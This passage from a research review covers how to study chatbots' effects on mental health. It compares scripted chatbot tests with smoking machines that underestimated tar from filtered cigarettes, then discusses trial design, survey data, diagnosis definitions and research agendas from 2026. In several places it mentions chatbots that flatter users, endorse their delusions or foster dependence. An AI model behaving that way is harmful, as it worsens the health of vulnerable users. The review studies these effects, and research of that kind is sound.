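Cigarette makers also changed their product when evidence of harm appeared. Filtered cigarettes rose from 1.4% of American sales in 1952 to over 40% by the end of the decade, according to *Illusion of filtration*, and companies made explicit health claims for the early brands. In 1966 a US Public Health Service review concluded that cigarettes with less tar and nicotine would probably be less harmful, according to *Cigarettes Butts and the Case for an Environmental Policy*.

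Smoking machines took standard puffs and measured less tar from weaker cigarettes. But people smoking them took deeper and more frequent puffs and covered the air holes. By 1984, several experiments had shown that smokers given weaker cigarettes made up almost completely for the lost nicotine, and possibly for the tar, according to *Cellular effects of smoke from "safer" cigarettes*.

Researchers still dispute whether filters helped at all. *Systematic review with meta-analysis of the epidemiological evidence in the 1900s* found that people who had smoked only filtered cigarettes had 0.69 times the lung cancer risk of people who had smoked only plain ones (interval 0.61 to 0.78). Its lead author, Peter Lee, has long been a consultant to tobacco companies, but other evidence also suggests a benefit. *Declining lung cancer mortality of young Australian women despite increased smoking* attributes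 the fall in deaths to lower tar, though it warns that national figures are weak evidence about individual smokers.

In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute objected that many studies had adjusted for the number of cigarettes smoked per day. If people smoke more because each cigarette gives them less nicotine, this adjustment removes part of the harm from the estimate. Fang and colleagues made a similar mistake in the first version of their chatbot trial by adjusting for time spent talking. *Illusion of filtration* adds that filtered cigarettes may contain less tobacco, which earlier studies did not account for.

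Filtered cigarettes are not safe even on the favourable estimate. If smokers of plain cigarettes had 15 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, smokers of filtered cigarettes would still have about 10 times the risk (0.69 × 15). *The effect of smoking on lung cancer* also describes American and Japanese research suggesting that filters changed the most common type of lung cancer from squamous cell carcinoma to adenocarcinoma.

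Scripted tests of chatbots, like smoking machines, don't capture how people may change their behavior when the product changes. If a company halves the share of replies that endorse a delusion, but the new model is so pleasant that people talk to it for twice as long, they will read as many endorsements as before. Other users may switch to a rival product or ask the new model to behave like the old one. A company that claims to have made its chatbot safer should therefore measure users' health as well as the chatbot's replies.

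### Studying behaviours instead of brand names

A finding about GPT-4o may be useless once nobody uses that model. Researchers can keep their results useful for longer by studying features that many models share, such as sycophancy, warmth, claims to be conscious, and memory of earlier conversations. For example, a finding that memory makes lonely people more dependent would apply to any chatbot with a similar memory.

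A trial of a chatbot's memory feature could continue while the underlying model changed. If half the participants have memory switched on and half have it off, the company can replace the model five times without spoiling the comparison, provided both groups get each new model on the same day. Researchers could also check whether memory had a similar effect with every model. If the effect varied widely, they would know not to generalise from one model to the next.

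In a cohort study, researchers could combine each person's hours of use with a score for how each chatbot version behaves, much as they might multiply cigarettes smoked by the tar in each. The score should come from standard test conversations. If researchers scored each person's own conversations, someone who voiced more delusions would receive more agreement with them, and the agreement would seem to have caused the illness. Researchers would still need to read a sample of real conversations, because standard tests can misrepresent actual use, as smoking machines did when they measured less tar than smokers inhaled.

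*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, could supply such scores. It used 809 measures of behaviour to grade ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. The best and worst models were 38.6 percentage points apart in how often they avoided harmful behaviour, but only 15.9 points apart in how often they showed helpful behaviour. The larger difference is useful for a health study, which needs people to have different exposures. A majority of experts agreed with the automated grader in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, so the scores would contain some error. It is also not known whether a model's score predicts anything about its users' health.

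### Disappearing non-users and changing diagnoses

Doll and Hill could compare smokers with the 17% of doctors who had never smoked, but researchers may soon struggle to find young people who have never used a chatbot. AJMC (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 64% of American teenagers had used one and 28% did so daily. Those who have never used one may be unusual in ways that affect their health, such as having strict parents or no internet access at home.

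Only a minority of people use chatbots for emotional support, but the share is growing. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the share of Americans aged 12 to 21 who had asked a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in about a year. In England the figure seems far lower. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students, in which 2.7% used chatbots for that purpose. Nearly all of those who did also sought help elsewhere.

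The wording probably explains much of the gap, though the countries and age groups also differ. A teenager who complains to ChatGPT about a bad day might not call it mental health support. The definition also affects how large a study must be. Detecting a doubled risk of psychosis would take about 350,000 person-years if 19.2% of a cohort were exposed, and about 2.4 million if 2.7% were.

Studies that compare heavy users with light users don't need people who never use chatbots. Neither do trials that randomise features, since everyone in the trial can have a chatbot. But if even light use is harmful, comparing heavy and light users will underestimate the total harm. Researchers who want to record what people's lives were like before heavy use need to start soon, particularly with children.

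The studies should also record use as it happens. *Use of Mobile Phones and Radiofrequency-Emitting Devices in the COSMOS-France Cohort* notes that people's memories of their phone use differed greatly from phone company records, and that the errors differed between people with and without the disease. Another COSMOS paper, *Validation of exposure assessment and assessment of recruitment methods*, adds that healthy people who did not use mobile phones were less willing to take part as controls.

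Researchers could limit the effect of dropout by asking participants at the start for permission to follow their health records even if they stop answering questionnaires. Hospital records do not capture loneliness, so researchers could also try harder to reach a random sample of dropouts and ask them about it. If the dropouts were much lonelier than those who stayed, the main result would need correcting.

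Diagnoses can change too. "AI psychosis" is not a formal diagnosis, and UCSF (2026) reports that psychiatrists there prefer "AI-associated psychosis" because they do not know whether chatbots cause it. If either term became a formal diagnosis, recorded cases could jump even if no more people were falling ill. The diagnosis would also be useless as the outcome in a study of causes, because by definition everyone who had it would have used a chatbot. Researchers should count all cases of psychosis, using the same criteria every year, and have the diagnoses confirmed by psychiatrists who do not know about the patient's chatbot use.

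### Research plans made in 2026

Three groups of experts published research plans in 2026. The newest is from the AI Psychological Research Coalition, which held its first conference at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October and announced the results in AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026). Participants agreed on seven areas that urgently need research, which SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) lists:

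- mental illness, including crises and deaths
- thinking, including learning and self-control
- social functioning, including attachment and relationships
- people's inner lives, including identity and how they manage emotions
- overreliance and dependence, including use that resembles addiction
- knowledge and information
- human development, especially in children and adolescents

These areas cover every outcome in the table at the start of this section, but the list does not specify which groups studies should compare, or for how long. The coalition's practical plans may be more useful. It intends to share research infrastructure, coordinate funding opportunities and continuously update a review of the evidence. Shared infrastructure could make a large difference, because few universities could recruit 174,000 people or negotiate with every chatbot company on their own.

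Several of the coalition's backers campaign against technology companies. One of them, the children's advocacy group Fairplay, called the coalition the AI Psychological *Harms* Research Coalition when announcing its support. Campaigners can help pay for good research, but a group that expects to find harm has particular reason to state in advance what result would change its mind.

On 29 January 2026, more than 30 experts met at an online workshop supported by the World Health Organization (WHO). WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) reports their three recommendations. The first was that governments, health systems and companies treat generative AI as a public mental health concern, including products not designed for mental health. The second was that assessments of AI track its effects on mental health, including long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence.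 The third was that clinicians and people with experience of mental illness help design AI tools meant for support. The second recommendation is the closest to the studies described here, and one participant called for independent funding for such studies. Figueroa, in *Responsible AI for Youth Mental Health*, mentions plans for working groups and new research projects.

Linardon, Firth and colleagues (2026) set out four priorities for AI in mental health care in *Multidisciplinary research priorities for artificial intelligence in mental health*, which The Lancet Psychiatry published online in July. The priorities are stronger evidence and safety standards, ethics and patients' views, the changing role of clinicians, and practical ways to introduce AI into health systems. Under the first, the researchers call for trials that compare treatments, standard safety tests, and rules that can adapt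 as products change. Such trials would show whether a chatbot designed as a treatment works, but not how talking to ChatGPT every night without a doctor's involvement affects someone.

Researchers disagree about whether the main lesson of social media is to act sooner or to do better studies. Mitch Prinstein (2025), a psychologist who helped to found the coalition, told a US Senate committee that there was no need to wait for long-term studies before acting, because decades of research on child development already gave reasons for concern. Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) argue in *From social media to artificial intelligence* that flawed studies led people to misunderstand the harms of social media, and that researchers will repeat the mistake with AI unless they fix those flaws first.

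### Studies under way

The studies under way or planned are much smaller in scope than those needed to settle the question. The Oxford Internet Institute's randomised trial of prolonged chatbot use is part of a project running from January to December 2026. It will test whether months of conversation change what people expect of others and how willing they are to help or harm them. It will also examine whether chatbots with female voices or personas reinforce stereotypes about women. The trial could reveal an early step towards loss of social contact, but it is not designed to measure psychosis, suicide or depression.

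UCSF and Stanford planned to start their study of patients' chat logs and treatment records in 2026. It covers only people who are already ill, so it cannot show how much chatbots raise the risk of a first episode.

The Child Mind Institute, an American non-profit, has announced a one-year project to find reliable ways of tracking young people's mental health alongside their chatbot use. It will combine clinical assessments, digital journals and chat histories with identifying details removed. The OpenAI Foundation supports the project, but the institute says it is developing and running the research independently and will share all the data. One year is too short to observe social development, but a 15-year cohort study will need the kind of measures the project is trying to develop.
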